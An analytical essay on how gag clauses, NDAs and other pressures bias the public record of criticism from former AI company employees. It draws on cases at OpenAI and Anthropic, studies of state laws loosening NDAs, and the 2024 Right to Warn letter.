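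People who speak despite a gag clause are not typical of those who share their doubts. Kokotajlo believed he was giving up about $2 million in equity to keep his "freedom to speak up" (TIME, *Daniel Kokotajlo*). Someone with milder doubts would probably have signed. The threat of losing equity therefore mostly silences people who are less worried, which leaves too few critics on the public record but makes the average critic more alarmed than the average worried leaver.

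Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, is a more recent case of an unusually motivated speaker. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had left two months before his Anthropic equity would have vested. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but worried about what the race would force companies to do later. So his resignation is good evidence that people who build these systems are frightened, and much weaker evidence about how Anthropic handles a failed test.

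The press tends to blur this difference. Fortune's headline for the Associated Press story *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) described a researcher alarmed at "what he saw in 3 years of working at the lab". The three years covered both companies, as the story makes clear, and Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. A contented engineer's farewell message would be very unlikely to reach as many.

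Volunteers lean towards alarm in other settings too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before an event at Harvard University, attendees typically put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe at 40–60%. In a 2023 survey of 1,321 AI researchers, the median answer to a closely related question was 5%. Much of the gap is probably because the attendees had chosen to spend their time on AI risk, but they also differed from the researchers in other ways and answered a slightly different question more than two years later.

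Insiders who publish a personal estimate also usually give one well above the survey median. After Coxon's resignation, Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) includes two higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50% with no stated date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if nobody regulates or slows the technology. Irving says he never signed OpenAI's exit agreement. The average of these three numbers wouldn't reflect a typical insider's view, because insiders who think the risk is 1% rarely announce it.

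Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon similarly wrote that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, but that he hears the same people express fear. If Marks and Coxon are right, the junior staff who resign publicly may be no more frightened than the senior staff who stay and say little. However, both men had already decided to warn the public and may have sought out colleagues who agreed with them.

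### Reading too much into silence

A forecaster who knows about gag clauses can easily overcorrect by treating every silent leaver as a silenced critic. In the example, 98 of B's 100 leavers say nothing, but only 38 of them are worried, and the other 60 have no serious concern to report. At A, which has no clause, 98 leavers are also silent, and only 8 of them are worried. Counting all the silence as criticism would make both companies look equally bad, so the forecaster would be no better at telling A from B than someone who had never heard of the clause.

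A milder version of the same mistake is to apply B's speaking rate to everyone. If the forecaster wrongly assumes that A has a clause like B's, they will divide A's two critics by 5% and estimate 40 worried leavers instead of 10.

Something like this happened after OpenAI released its former staff from their non-disparagement terms. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* counted over 500 people who might have signed the exit agreement and only 5 who had publicly reported a release, and concluded that OpenAI had probably not sent the release email to everyone. Piper disagreed in the comments. She said that about half a dozen former employees she had spoken to before the release had all since told her they were free, and that many others had confirmed the same. She knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received the email, apart from people with mutual agreements. She was also not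 surprised that most people in that position would make no public statement.

Piper's contacts were also a selected group, since they were willing to talk to a reporter. But she argued that OpenAI could hardly have released them selectively while leaving most others bound, and would have gained little by trying. If she was right, most of the 500 were free to speak and about 1% of them said so. Some names, including Irving's, also had to be removed from the post's list after people reported that they had never signed. Interpreting one person's silence therefore requires facts about that person that a head count doesn't include.

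### When each error wins

A gag clause always makes the public record more positive, but the record will still be too negative overall if worried former employees speak more often than contented ones.

Most contented people don't bother to speak. 360info, a website that publishes researchers' work for general readers, describes restaurants that look polarising online because only angry and delighted diners post reviews. Suppose that 1% of contented leavers from A and B speak publicly. B then has 2 public critics and, on average, 0.6 public admirers, so about 77% of those who speak are critics, although only 40% of its leavers are worried. Without the clause, B would have 8 critics, and they would make up 93% of those who speak. By this measure the clause brings B's record closer to the truth, but it does so by silencing six people with serious concerns.

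The direction of the bias therefore depends partly on how someone reads the record. In fact, 40% of B's former staff are worried. A journalist who interviews all the outspoken ones will conclude that about three-quarters are worried. An investor who counts critics and assumes that everyone else was happy will put the figure at 2%.

On balance, the public record is probably too rosy about what happened inside any one company, because there are few accounts besides the company's own. This is especially likely while a harsh clause is still secret, as OpenAI's was until May 2024. The record is probably too alarming about how dangerous AI is in general, because former employees can discuss that without criticising anyone, and frightening estimates spread furthest. This alarming bias should also grow after a company drops its clause, since worried former employees can then speak and contented ones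 still have little reason to.

These errors sometimes cancel out, but not reliably. A forecaster makes both by raising the estimated probability of catastrophe because of one insider's fears, then trusting a particular company because few of its former employees have complained.

### Why comparisons suffer most

Insiders can speak about the whole industry far more freely than about their own employers. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. They warned that AI might advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, and that competition discourages each company from slowing down alone. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a cofounder of Anthropic, both signed. The statement is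 strong evidence of worry across the industry, but it doesn't single out any company, so it doesn't help a forecaster decide which one to trust.

Anonymous surveys help in the same lopsided way. Researchers have asked thousands of people in the field how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, and a non-disparagement clause doesn't stop anyone from answering. But the Future of Life Institute could not find a staff survey that would show at which companies people feel safe raising concerns.

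Another reason is that the total is easier to correct than the comparison between A and B. Across both companies, 50 of 200 leavers are worried, and B's clause cuts the expected number of critics from 10 to 4. A forecaster who ignores the clause will estimate 20 worried leavers instead of 50. The forecaster can correct that total with one number, the average speaking rate across the industry. Comparing A with B takes a separate speaking rate for each company, and errors in the two rates can compound.

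Chance makes this worse because the counts are so small. With no clause at either company, B would have more public critics than A about 97% of the time. If only B has the clause, that falls to about 40%, and the rest of the time the two companies tie or A has more. If both have it, B's expected count is again four times A's (2 against 0.5), but B has more critics only about 73% of the time. Rules that treat all companies alike but still let them silence people would therefore restore only part of the lost contrast.

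Clauses can also exaggerate the difference between companies. If only A, the better company, had the clause, it would have about 0.5 critics to B's 8, and B would look sixteen times worse when it is really four times worse. This pattern should be less common, because companies with more to hide have more reason to press departing employees to sign. But it can't be ruled out, since Anthropic used non-disparagement terms even though most people regarded it as the more cautious company.

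Biased information can still let people tell good from bad. In *Learning from Online Ratings*, Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024) fitted a model to data from eBay, where ratings are biased, and found that after 25 transactions buyers could correctly identify a seller's type more than 95% of the time. Buyers on eBay get a steady flow of ratings under one set of rules for every seller, whereas forecasters hear from a few critics from each AI company, and former employees of different companies have signed different contracts.

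When Coxon resigned, Nolan noted that most such public rebukes had been aimed at OpenAI and that Anthropic had largely avoided them. Anthropic may have been more careful, but it was also founded later, so its staff have had less time to leave. OpenAI's old clause was the harsher of the two, which suggests that the true gap before 2024 could have been even wider than it looked. OpenAI then publicly released most of its signers, while Anthropic promised only not to enforce its clause against safety concerns. That difference could since have tilted the count against OpenAI. Hubinger and Marks backed much of what Coxon said while they were still working at Anthropic, and Hubinger added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. So worried people at Anthropic can evidently speak about safety, at least when they are senior and someone else has spoken first. To compare the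 companies fairly, a forecaster would need to know how many worried people have left each one and what share of them spoke, and neither company has published either figure.

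## How much did public criticism rise where laws loosened gag clauses?

To measure a speaking rate directly, a researcher would need to observe the same people with and without a gag clause. California, New Jersey and Illinois came close to creating those conditions in 2019 and 2020, when they stopped employers from using NDAs and non-disparagement clauses to hide certain kinds of misconduct. Each law took effect on a known date, no other state passed anything as broad at the time, and workers in every state kept reviewing their employers online. If criticism jumped in those three states and not elsewhere, the clauses had probably been suppressing some of it.

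### The three laws

US employers use NDAs more than any other contract term that restricts workers after they leave. In a survey of 33,000 workers and 1,800 firms used in a 2022 working paper by Sockin and colleagues, 57% of workers had an NDA, at the top of the range cited earlier, and 88% of firms used them for at least some staff. The share of workers with NDAs ranged from 41% in construction to 70% in professional, scientific and technical services, and was 65% in the information industry, which includes software publishers.

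These agreements tend to be broad. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) cites a study of contracts from trade secret lawsuits, of which 97% covered anything the employer called confidential, 40% made no exception even for public information, and almost all had no end date. Contracts that end up in court may be stricter than most, but the study suggests that few employers limit these agreements to trade secrets.

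After 2017, the #MeToo movement showed that employers had used such agreements to keep victims of sexual harassment quiet, and state legislators responded. Since 1 January 2019, California employers may not make a job, raise or bonus depend on signing away the right to disclose unlawful acts in the workplace. The law names non-disparagement agreements, covers every kind of unlawful act and applies to agreements workers had already signed. New Jersey's law, in force since 18 March 2019, covers only claims of discrimination, retaliation or harassment, and only new contracts. Illinois's law, in force since 1 January 2020, voids terms that stop truthful statements about unlawful employment practices, but only in new contracts and only if the employer imposed the terms without negotiation.

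All three laws leave trade secrets protected, and none helps a worker who wants to criticize a lawful decision.

California also passed a companion law, the STAND Act, which bars secrecy about sexual harassment in many legal settlements. A policy brief from Stanford's Deborah L. Rhode Center on the Legal Profession (2026) describes research that did not find the dramatic harms critics had predicted. The researchers found a "liberation effect" among survivors, whom forced silence had left isolated, afraid of enforcement and struggling to find work.

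### How to separate the laws from everything else

Ratings in California might have fallen after January 2019 for reasons unrelated to NDAs. The usual way to account for this is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in places that passed a law with the change elsewhere over the same period.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the average review in California falls from 3.60 stars to 3.40 after the law, while the average in other states falls from 3.50 to 3.45. California's average fell by 0.20 stars and the other states' by 0.05, so the law's estimated effect is a fall of 0.15 stars. The subtraction removes any permanent gap between the states and any change that affected them all equally. The estimate is right if, without the law, California's average would have changed by the same amount as the other states'. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the law,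 but researchers can check whether the averages moved together before it.

The three states also raised their minimum wages, brought in harassment training and limited forced arbitration at the same time. These changes made the effect of the NDA laws harder to measure, because they could have improved jobs and pushed ratings up. Sockin and colleagues therefore added a third comparison, between industries where NDAs are common and those where they are rarer. A law about NDAs should matter more in finance, where 70% of workers have one, than in construction. The estimate is how much more ratings fell in high-NDA industries than in low-NDA industries in the three states, minus the same difference in other states.

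Their 2022 result can be written as

change in average rating = −0.270 × share of workers with an NDA

With a share of 0.6, ratings fell by 0.16 stars, or about 4.7% of the average rating of 3.48 out of 5.

### What happened on Glassdoor

Average ratings fell by about 6% once the laws took effect, according to the final version of this research, *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2026), published in PNAS. Reviewers mentioned harassment 24% more often and wrote about 8% more in the "Cons" box. The "Pros" box stayed the same length, which suggests that people hadn't simply started writing longer reviews. The Upjohn Institute, a US employment research body where Sojourner works, summarizes the results in *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026).

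The 2022 working paper used the same design on 3.65 million reviews, and its estimates differ somewhat from the published ones.

| Measure | Working paper, 2022 | Published paper, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | Down about 5% | Down about 6% |
| Mentions of harassment | Up 22% | Up 24% |
| Length of "Cons" | Up 8% | Up about 8% |
| Length of "Pros" | No clear change | No change |
| Advice to management | Up 3% | Up 6% |
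| Where ratings fell | About equally at low-rated and high-rated firms | Mainly at firms that already had low ratings |

The last row matters most to anyone comparing employers. The published result means that the clauses had mostly inflated the ratings of worse employers, and that the gap between good and bad firms widened when the clauses loosened. If every firm's ratings had fallen equally, job seekers would have ranked the firms as before. The working paper also found a wider spread, but the increase was small and noisy, with the standard deviation of firms' average ratings rising by 3%.

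The changes are modest in absolute terms. In the 2022 data, about 19 reviews in 1,000 used words related to harassment, so a rise of a fifth to a quarter means four or five more per 1,000. The share of one-star reviews rose about 2.3 percentage points from 14.3%, and the share of five-star reviews fell about 4.7 points from 32.3%.

Some people had evidently been softening their reviews rather than not posting at all. Among those who reviewed more than one job, the same person's ratings fell by 11%. Reviewers who gave three stars or fewer also became about 23% less likely to hide their job titles, which makes their criticism more useful to readers.

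### How far to trust the estimate

Sockin and colleagues tested several other explanations in the working paper, including news coverage. Newspapers wrote far more about NDAs around the time the laws passed, which could have led workers to speak up even if they didn't know about the law. Controlling for two years of earlier coverage shrank the effect on ratings by 20% and the effect on hidden job titles by 27%. Most of the effect remained, but the data can't show whether employers rewrote their contracts, stopped threatening people or did something else.

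The Weinstein scandal had also lowered ratings in the three states' high-NDA industries, but the effect faded within a year, well before the first law. Dropping reviews that arrived in suspicious bursts, which might be fakes planted by employers, made little difference to the results. The researchers also assigned the three laws' dates to randomly chosen states 500 times. In about 5% of these trials, the sham laws appeared to lower ratings by more than the real ones did, so chance is an unlikely but not negligible explanation.

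Much of the result comes from California. In the working paper's separate estimates for each state, California's law lowered ratings by about 6%, Illinois's by about 2%, and New Jersey's not at all. Sockin and colleagues note that the broader the law, the larger the drop, as one would expect if the laws were the cause. But this pattern is less consistent on Holstead and colleagues' reading, which treats the Illinois law as narrower than New Jersey's because it doesn't cover settlements and allows terms that the worker has negotiated.

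The third comparison also has a problem. A simpler analysis, which compares only high-NDA industries in the three states with those in the rest, finds that ratings fell by just 0.044 stars, or 1.2%. The estimate is larger when low-NDA industries serve as a benchmark, because ratings in industries such as construction and hotels seem to have risen in the three states. If better workplace rules raised ratings in all industries, the benchmark is right and the simpler analysis understates the effect. If higher minimum wages mainly pleased workers in low-paid industries, where NDAs are rarer, the benchmark is too high and the larger estimate overstates the effect. Controlling for average pay barely changed the result, which favours the larger estimate but isn't conclusive.

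### How much criticism had the clauses held back?

The rate at which unhappy people spoke up changed by more than the 5% or 6% fall in ratings, because ratings combine the views of happy and unhappy people.

Across the working paper's sample, 25.6% of reviews gave one or two stars and 55.5% gave four or five, so the odds of a bad review to a good one were about 0.46. With 60% of workers under NDAs, the laws raised the share of bad reviews by 3.9 percentage points and lowered the share of good ones by 5.3, which raises the odds to 0.59. If the true mix of happy and unhappy workers stayed the same, the odds rule from the restaurant example implies that unhappy workers became about 1.27 times as likely to speak as before, relative to happy ones. Their relative rate before the laws was 78.5% of the later rate.

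That figure averages workers who had an NDA with workers who didn't. If the 40% without one had always spoken freely, the relative speaking rate *x* of the other 60% follows from

0.4 + 0.6*x* = 0.785

so *x* is about 0.64. In other words, having an NDA cut an unhappy worker's speaking rate by roughly a third.

The calculation is rough. The true figure would be much lower if the simple analysis is more accurate than the one with the benchmark. It would be higher if many workers kept quiet after the laws changed because they hadn't heard about the change, or because their complaint concerned something lawful. Workers often believe they must obey contract terms that no court would enforce.

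Company B's clause in the earlier example cut the speaking rate by three-quarters, from 20% to 5%. A cut of a third would lower it to about 13%. B's 40 worried leavers would then produce about 5 public critics, compared with A's 2, and most forecasters would still notice that B looked worse. The practical question is which of these two cases AI companies' clauses resemble.

### Journalists and safety inspectors

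Holstead and colleagues looked for the same effect in the business press. They counted articles about 2,293 listed companies from 2018 to 2021, which gave about 31,560 observations, each covering one company in one quarter. After the laws took effect, companies with headquarters in the three states received 0.24 more articles a quarter than similar companies elsewhere, an increase of about 6% on the average of 3.9. All of the increase came in non-financial news, especially about legal trouble, crime and social responsibility. Financial coverage and the number of press releases the companies issued did not change, though a boom or slump in California would probably have affected them.

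The share of non-financial articles with a negative tone also rose by one percentage point. Share prices reacted more strongly to negative articles than before, which suggests that reporters were finding things investors hadn't known.

The evidence that employees caused this rise is weaker. Holstead and colleagues searched the articles for signs that a reporter had spoken to employees or anonymous sources, and found an increase of 0.015 articles a quarter, or one extra article per company about every 17 years. The measure counts phrases such as "people familiar with the matter", which may refer to lawyers or rivals, and it misses employees who tip off a reporter but never appear in the story. If 0.015 is close to right, though, articles that openly draw on employees make up only a small part of the 0.24 increase.

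Something other than the laws may have drawn reporters to these companies. California's technology giants received a lot of hostile coverage from 2019 to 2021, and comparing companies within the same industry only partly removes that effect. The study also had just one year of data before the first law, which is little time to check whether the states had been following similar trends. Unlike Glassdoor ratings, press coverage responded in New Jersey too.

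Workers also took more complaints to the authorities. Cheng, Li and Yang, in *Non-Disclosure Agreements, Whistleblowing, and Workplace Safety*, found a significant rise in whistleblower-prompted inspections by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator. Inspectors also reported more violations in the states with the new laws. The effect was larger in industries that use NDAs heavily. Sockin and colleagues, in the 2022 working paper, estimated that complaint-driven OSHA inspections rose by 43%, but the estimate was too noisy to rule out no effect, and workers had new things to complain about during the pandemic. They also estimated that sexual harassment charges filed with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission rose by 26%.

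Inspections are more valuable evidence for a forecaster than bad reviews, which record one person's opinion, because an inspector can enter the building and check. The laws seem to have brought out some testimony that officials could verify.

### Did the workplaces get worse?

Complaints could have risen because people were freer to complain or because workplaces in the three states got worse at the same time. If workplaces did get worse, the Glassdoor results would be weak evidence about the effect of gag clauses.

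deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, found the opposite. They studied 13 states that restricted NDAs between 2018 and 2020, most of them more narrowly than California, and compared each company's sites in those states with the same company's sites elsewhere. Injuries fell by about 6%, total hours worked by about 4%, and staff turnover by about one percentage point. Recorded safety and employment violations fell slightly. In a sample of 50.3 million job postings by listed US companies, the companies also filled vacancies 2.1% faster, which on an average vacancy of about 38.5 days saves less than a day.

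Their explanation is that when employers can hide bad conditions, job seekers stop treating a lack of complaints as a sign of good ones, so even decent employers gain little from improving. Loosening the clauses restores the incentive to improve. If this is right, jobs in the three states became somewhat better even as reviews became harsher, and the increase in criticism came from freer speech.

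The improvement may be somewhat smaller than estimated. Cheng and colleagues found that injuries fell at sites where whistleblowers had prompted an inspection, but then rose at the same companies' sites in states without the laws, perhaps because managers moved attention or dangerous work between sites. The study by deHaan and colleagues uses those other sites as its benchmark. If injuries rose there because of the laws, the comparison counts the same shift twice, once as a fall in one state and again as a rise in the other.

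### Would the effect be as large at an AI company?

No such study exists for AI companies, so a forecaster has to use the one-third estimate and adjust it. A forecaster could easily confuse how much criticism a gag clause hides while it is in force with how much a law like California's would bring out.

Many safety worries at AI companies concern lawful conduct, such as releasing a model after a week of testing when the safety team wanted a month. The state laws did not void clauses against that kind of criticism, so the Glassdoor estimate captures only part of what clauses hide, and the full effect of a clause at an AI company should be larger. For the same reason, a law that protects only speech about unlawful acts would bring out less criticism at an AI company than it did among employers in general. This is one reason legislators have begun to write protections specifically for AI staff.

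California has in effect already tried loosening gag clauses. Its 2019 law applied in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters, and in 2022 the state extended its limits on silencing people about unlawful conduct to severance agreements. OpenAI still used its exit agreement until May 2024, and leaked documents, not either law, exposed it.

Glassdoor reviewers' criticism went beyond what the law protected, though. In the working paper, their ratings of pay, career opportunities and work-life balance also fell, even though a mediocre salary is legal. Perhaps they had heard that NDAs no longer counted for much and didn't look into the details. AI researchers with a lot of money at stake are more likely to ask a lawyer, who will tell them how little the law covers, and this further reduces the effect of such a law.

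However, the estimate is probably too low for the testimony that matters most in AI, because it comes from anonymous Glassdoor reviews. NDAs were a fairly weak deterrent to anonymous reviews, but they should deter people much more from giving interviews under their own names. Forecasters depend on named testimony more than job seekers do, because they have little reason to trust an unknown speaker's claim about a skipped safety test.

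It is unclear whether gag clauses frighten AI staff more because they are few and easy to identify. One would expect so, since only a handful of people may have attended the meeting that a leaver wants to describe, and the company could guess the source of even an anonymous account. The Glassdoor effect was larger at small firms and at firms operating in a single state, but the differences were well within the noise. In the press study, by contrast, companies in the top half of the sample by staff numbers gained 0.56 non-financial articles a quarter, while smaller ones showed no clear gain.

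Both findings make sense if identifiable people have several reasons to keep quiet. An employee whose manager would recognise the story can expect to suffer for telling it, with or without a gag clause. Removing the clause leaves the other reasons in place. So being easy to identify makes AI staff more silent overall, but it doesn't necessarily increase the share of that silence caused by gag clauses.

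The gain in press coverage came entirely from companies that reporters already wrote about often. Reporters also write often about the leading AI companies, so a former employee who is free to talk will have no trouble finding a journalist. This makes the effect larger at those companies.

The money at stake probably makes the biggest difference. A Glassdoor reviewer risks a lawyer's letter and perhaps a lawsuit. Suppose a typical reviewer sees a 1% chance of a $20,000 legal bill, an expected cost of $200. The leaver in the earlier example, with $2 million in vested units, faced an expected cost a thousand times as large. OpenAI's leavers often had millions at stake, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. The state data include no stakes near that size, so they can't show how far the speaking rate would fall under them, though a fall of only a third would be surprisingly small.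 Anthropic's old severance terms, which put no vested shares at risk, were closer to what ordinary workers face.

Strong motivation works against all this, because the most alarmed former employees, such as Kokotajlo, speak despite the threat, and few Glassdoor reviewers feel as strongly about a bad manager. But people that motivated are a minority even among worried employees.

deHaan and colleagues found no statistically significant change in how fast companies filled high-skill or remote jobs, though the estimate for high-skill jobs was about 60% as large as the one for low-skill jobs, so the result shouldn't be read as zero. They suggest that skilled applicants have other ways to learn what an employer is like. An AI researcher considering a company can ask a friend who works there, and state law has little effect on that conversation. The finding is therefore evidence that gag clauses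 mislead skilled insiders less, but it doesn't extend to outside forecasters, who mostly lack such friends and depend on the public record.

Companies may also adapt. Chen, Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Anti-Harassment Policy and the Startup Labor Market*, studied startups in states that weakened NDAs in cases of sexual harassment. The startups promoted more women and saw more male managers leave, but they also hired fewer women and raised less venture capital. Chen and colleagues think employers hired fewer women because they saw a greater legal risk. An AI company that could no longer silence critics might likewise avoid hiring people it expected to become critics. Those people would then never gain the inside knowledge to testify about, and the gain from loosening the clauses would shrink over the years. A study that covers only the first two or three years after a law would miss most of this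 effect.

These differences suggest that a plain non-disparagement clause with no equity behind it cuts the rate at which worried AI staff speak out by at least a third, the estimate for ordinary workers. They also suggest that OpenAI's old agreement cut it by much more, perhaps by as much as the three-quarters assumed for company B. The claim about OpenAI is a judgement, because nobody has measured the agreement's effect.

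Nobody is likely to measure it soon, either, because too few people are involved. The Glassdoor study needed millions of reviews to detect its effect. Suppose 40 worried employees leave company B before it drops its clause and 40 more leave after, and that the clause had cut the share who spoke publicly by a third. The expected number of critics would rise from about 5 to 8. The actual count would fail to rise about one time in four by chance, and a rise of that size could easily happen at a company that had changed nothing.

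## How much of AI insiders' silence comes from gag clauses rather than other causes?

A non-disparagement clause that cuts public criticism by a third may still explain very little of the silence around a company. In an invented example, 100 people leave an AI company with serious worries, and 40 of them would say so in public if nothing stood in their way. NDAs stop half of the 40, fear of harming their careers and friends stops three-quarters of the remaining 20, and a non-disparagement clause stops a third of the last five. About three people speak (40 × 1/2 × 1/4 × 2/3 = 3.3). If the company dropped the non-disparagement clause, five would speak, so public criticism would grow by half, but 95 of the 100 would still be silent.

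If the company dropped only its NDAs, 6.7 people would speak, and if only the fear went away, 13.3 would. Removing each of the three obstacles separately would add a total of 15 critics, while removing all three together would add almost 37. The totals differ because many people whom the NDA would have stopped already had another reason to keep quiet. So nobody can divide the silence into shares that add up to 100%. An analyst can still ask which statements each obstacle keeps out, and how many of them would become public if a company removed only that obstacle.

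### The Right to Warn letter

In an open letter published on 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind blamed much of insiders' silence on contracts. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) argued that AI companies know a great deal that outsiders don't about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, but have only weak duties to tell governments and no duty to tell the public. The signers wrote that employees could fill the gap, but "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns", except to the companies that may be failing to address them. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws offer little help because they focus on illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried the signers involved nothing illegal. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio,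 Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

It came out 13 days after OpenAI began releasing former staff from their non-disparagement clauses. That timing supports the argument, because people seem to have spoken up as soon as they could. Hilton wrote on LessWrong that summer that he had been under a non-disparagement agreement until the release.

The signatures also point to another cause, fear of retaliation at work. Six of the 13 signers were anonymous. All four current OpenAI employees withheld their names, while five of the seven former OpenAI employees gave theirs. If anonymity had been random among those 11 people, all four current employees would have been anonymous only about 5% of the time. The non-disparagement clause probably does not explain the pattern, because current employees had not yet been given exit papers and OpenAI had just removed the clause from those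 papers. NDAs probably do not explain it either, since everyone on the list presumably had one. The obvious difference is that the four still had jobs to lose, and the signers wrote that some of them feared retaliation.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee who signed by name. He had earlier accepted Anthropic's non-disparagement terms, which evidently didn't stop him from criticising the industry in general.

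The signers made four demands. Only the first deals directly with non-disparagement clauses, and a company could meet it in full without meeting the other three. In it, the signers asked companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity. They also wanted a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, a culture of open criticism that still protects trade secrets, and no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

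OpenAI had set up an anonymous integrity hotline and a Safety and Security Committee, according to The Decoder, a news site about AI. Sam Altman, the chief executive, sat on the committee, so an employee worried about his decisions had little reason to find it reassuring. A report to a company hotline also adds nothing to the public record unless somebody discloses it.

### Barnes's ranking

Beth Barnes of METR, who signed OpenAI's exit agreement, thinks non-disparagement clauses matter less than other pressures in keeping researchers quiet. In the LessWrong discussion of the agreement, she agreed that many researchers, including her, had felt unable to share their criticisms of AI companies beyond a few trusted people.

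She put confidentiality agreements first. They already cover what people saw at work, so the non-disparagement clause adds a restriction only on criticism based on public information.

Companies can also discourage criticism without a contract. A company that dislikes a critic might be less willing to collaborate on research, or might enforce its confidentiality rules more strictly against that person. It might also make life harder for the critic's friends who still work there, or lie to them about the critic's conduct. An organisation like METR is especially exposed, since it depends on companies for much of its access to unreleased models.

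Her third force was the wish to be a researcher or neutral expert rather than a campaigner. Hilton made a similar point about former OpenAI staff who went into AI policy or safety testing. People in those jobs avoid attacking individual companies because it would make them look partisan, so the clause might not stop them from saying much that they wanted to say.

Barnes said that financial penalties had never affected her decisions, and that she had assumed the clause didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism. But she thought signing it probably had some effect on her, because she wanted a reputation for keeping her agreements so that companies could trust her with confidential information.

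Her account is credible, partly because she had no obvious reason to excuse a clause she opposed. But she was an unusual signer. She had made a legally binding pledge in 2021 to donate 80% of any OpenAI equity, and she had sold all her equity the year before she wrote. She was also fairly sure it had never occurred to her that OpenAI could take the equity back. If so, the threat of losing it could not have frightened her. Kokotajlo knew about the threat when he refused to sign.

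Other former employees in the discussion had different reasons for staying silent. The one who had asked permission before mentioning the release had worked at OpenAI in 2017, when it was still purely a nonprofit, so had no equity to lose. Another commenter guessed that many former employees in senior policy jobs had planned to ignore the clause or had forgotten it. Someone replied that outsiders couldn't rely on this unless those people said so, and that even a lawsuit they were likely to win would cost them a lot. That seems right. The post had at first counted at least 12 former OpenAI employees working on AI policy and six working on safety evaluations, and a government that takes their advice needs to know what they have promised not to say.

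Barnes's account and the open letter conflict less than they appear to, because NDAs are central to both and are also gag clauses. Barnes's ranking makes gag clauses the leading cause of the silence if the term includes NDAs, but gives them a small share if it means only non-disparagement clauses.

### What happened after OpenAI released its leavers

OpenAI's release of former employees from its gag clause on 22 May 2024 offers a rough test. If the clause had been holding back a lot of criticism, more of it should have appeared afterwards.

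In the two years before the release, at least three former employees criticised the company publicly under their own names. Geoffrey Irving did so during the fight over Altman's brief removal in November 2023, and Kokotajlo did so after resigning in 2024. Jan Leike wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute", or processing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", as Lawfare, a legal and security publication, reported. Irving had never signed the exit agreement and Kokotajlo had refused to, so the clause didn't cover at least two of these three critics, as one would expect if it worked.

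In the two years after the release, at least nine did.

- Hilton, Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler signed the June 2024 letter, which criticised AI companies in general.
- Suchir Balaji argued in October 2024 that OpenAI's use of other people's work to train its models failed the tests for fair use, an exception in US copyright law. He said that ChatGPT had reduced traffic to sites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions (Fortune (2024) covered his blog post).
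- Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's work on readiness for artificial general intelligence, resigned the same month after more than six years. Obsolete's *End of an Era* reported his view that neither OpenAI nor any other lab was ready for it.
- Steven Adler, another safety researcher, said in January 2025 that AI labs were taking a risky gamble, as Fortune (2025) reported.
- Zoë Hitzig resigned in February 2026 with an essay in The New York Times about advertising in ChatGPT.

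If criticism were equally likely in each period, a split at least as lopsided towards the later period as three to nine would happen by chance about 7% of the time. Without the letter, the split is three to five (counting Kokotajlo, who also criticised OpenAI separately), and one at least that lopsided would happen by chance about 36% of the time. Both figures treat critics as independent, but critics encourage one another, so the evidence is weaker still. Such counts also miss people who criticised the company in places few reporters read.

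The release could free only people who had already signed the clause. Balaji, Brundage, Adler and Hitzig all left after OpenAI had removed it from its standard papers, and Kokotajlo never signed it. That leaves the other four signers of the letter as people the release may have freed to speak, and Hilton is the clearest case. Even if it freed all four, they are less than 1% of the roughly 500 people who may have signed the clause. So few people speaking out doesn't prove that the clause was harmless, because most of the 500 probably had no serious worry to report.

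Many other things changed at OpenAI during the same four years. ChatGPT came out six months into the earlier period and made the company famous, so reporters became more interested in its former staff. By May 2024, at least seven people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left within about six months, The Decoder reported, citing Vox. OpenAI dissolved the team that Leike had led with Ilya Sutskever, to which it had promised 20% of its computing power. It disbanded Brundage's team in October 2024 and a third, Mission Alignment, in February 2026, according to The Next Web. Each closure gave more people a reason to be angry, whatever their contracts allowed. Others objected to things that did not exist earlier, such as advertising in ChatGPT.

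A better test would compare OpenAI with a company that kept its clauses, as the studies of state laws compared California with other states. No clean comparison exists, because Anthropic softened its clauses within weeks of OpenAI, and xAI's are unknown. Google DeepMind, which has a lifetime clause in London, comes closest, but Sofia Liguori criticised the company publicly anyway. Tech Brew (2026) counted at least four prominent people at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI who resigned publicly within a single week in February 2026. Criticism was growing across the industry, so OpenAI's release of former employees from their clauses can't explain all of the growth at OpenAI.

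### What the critics of 2026 were free to say

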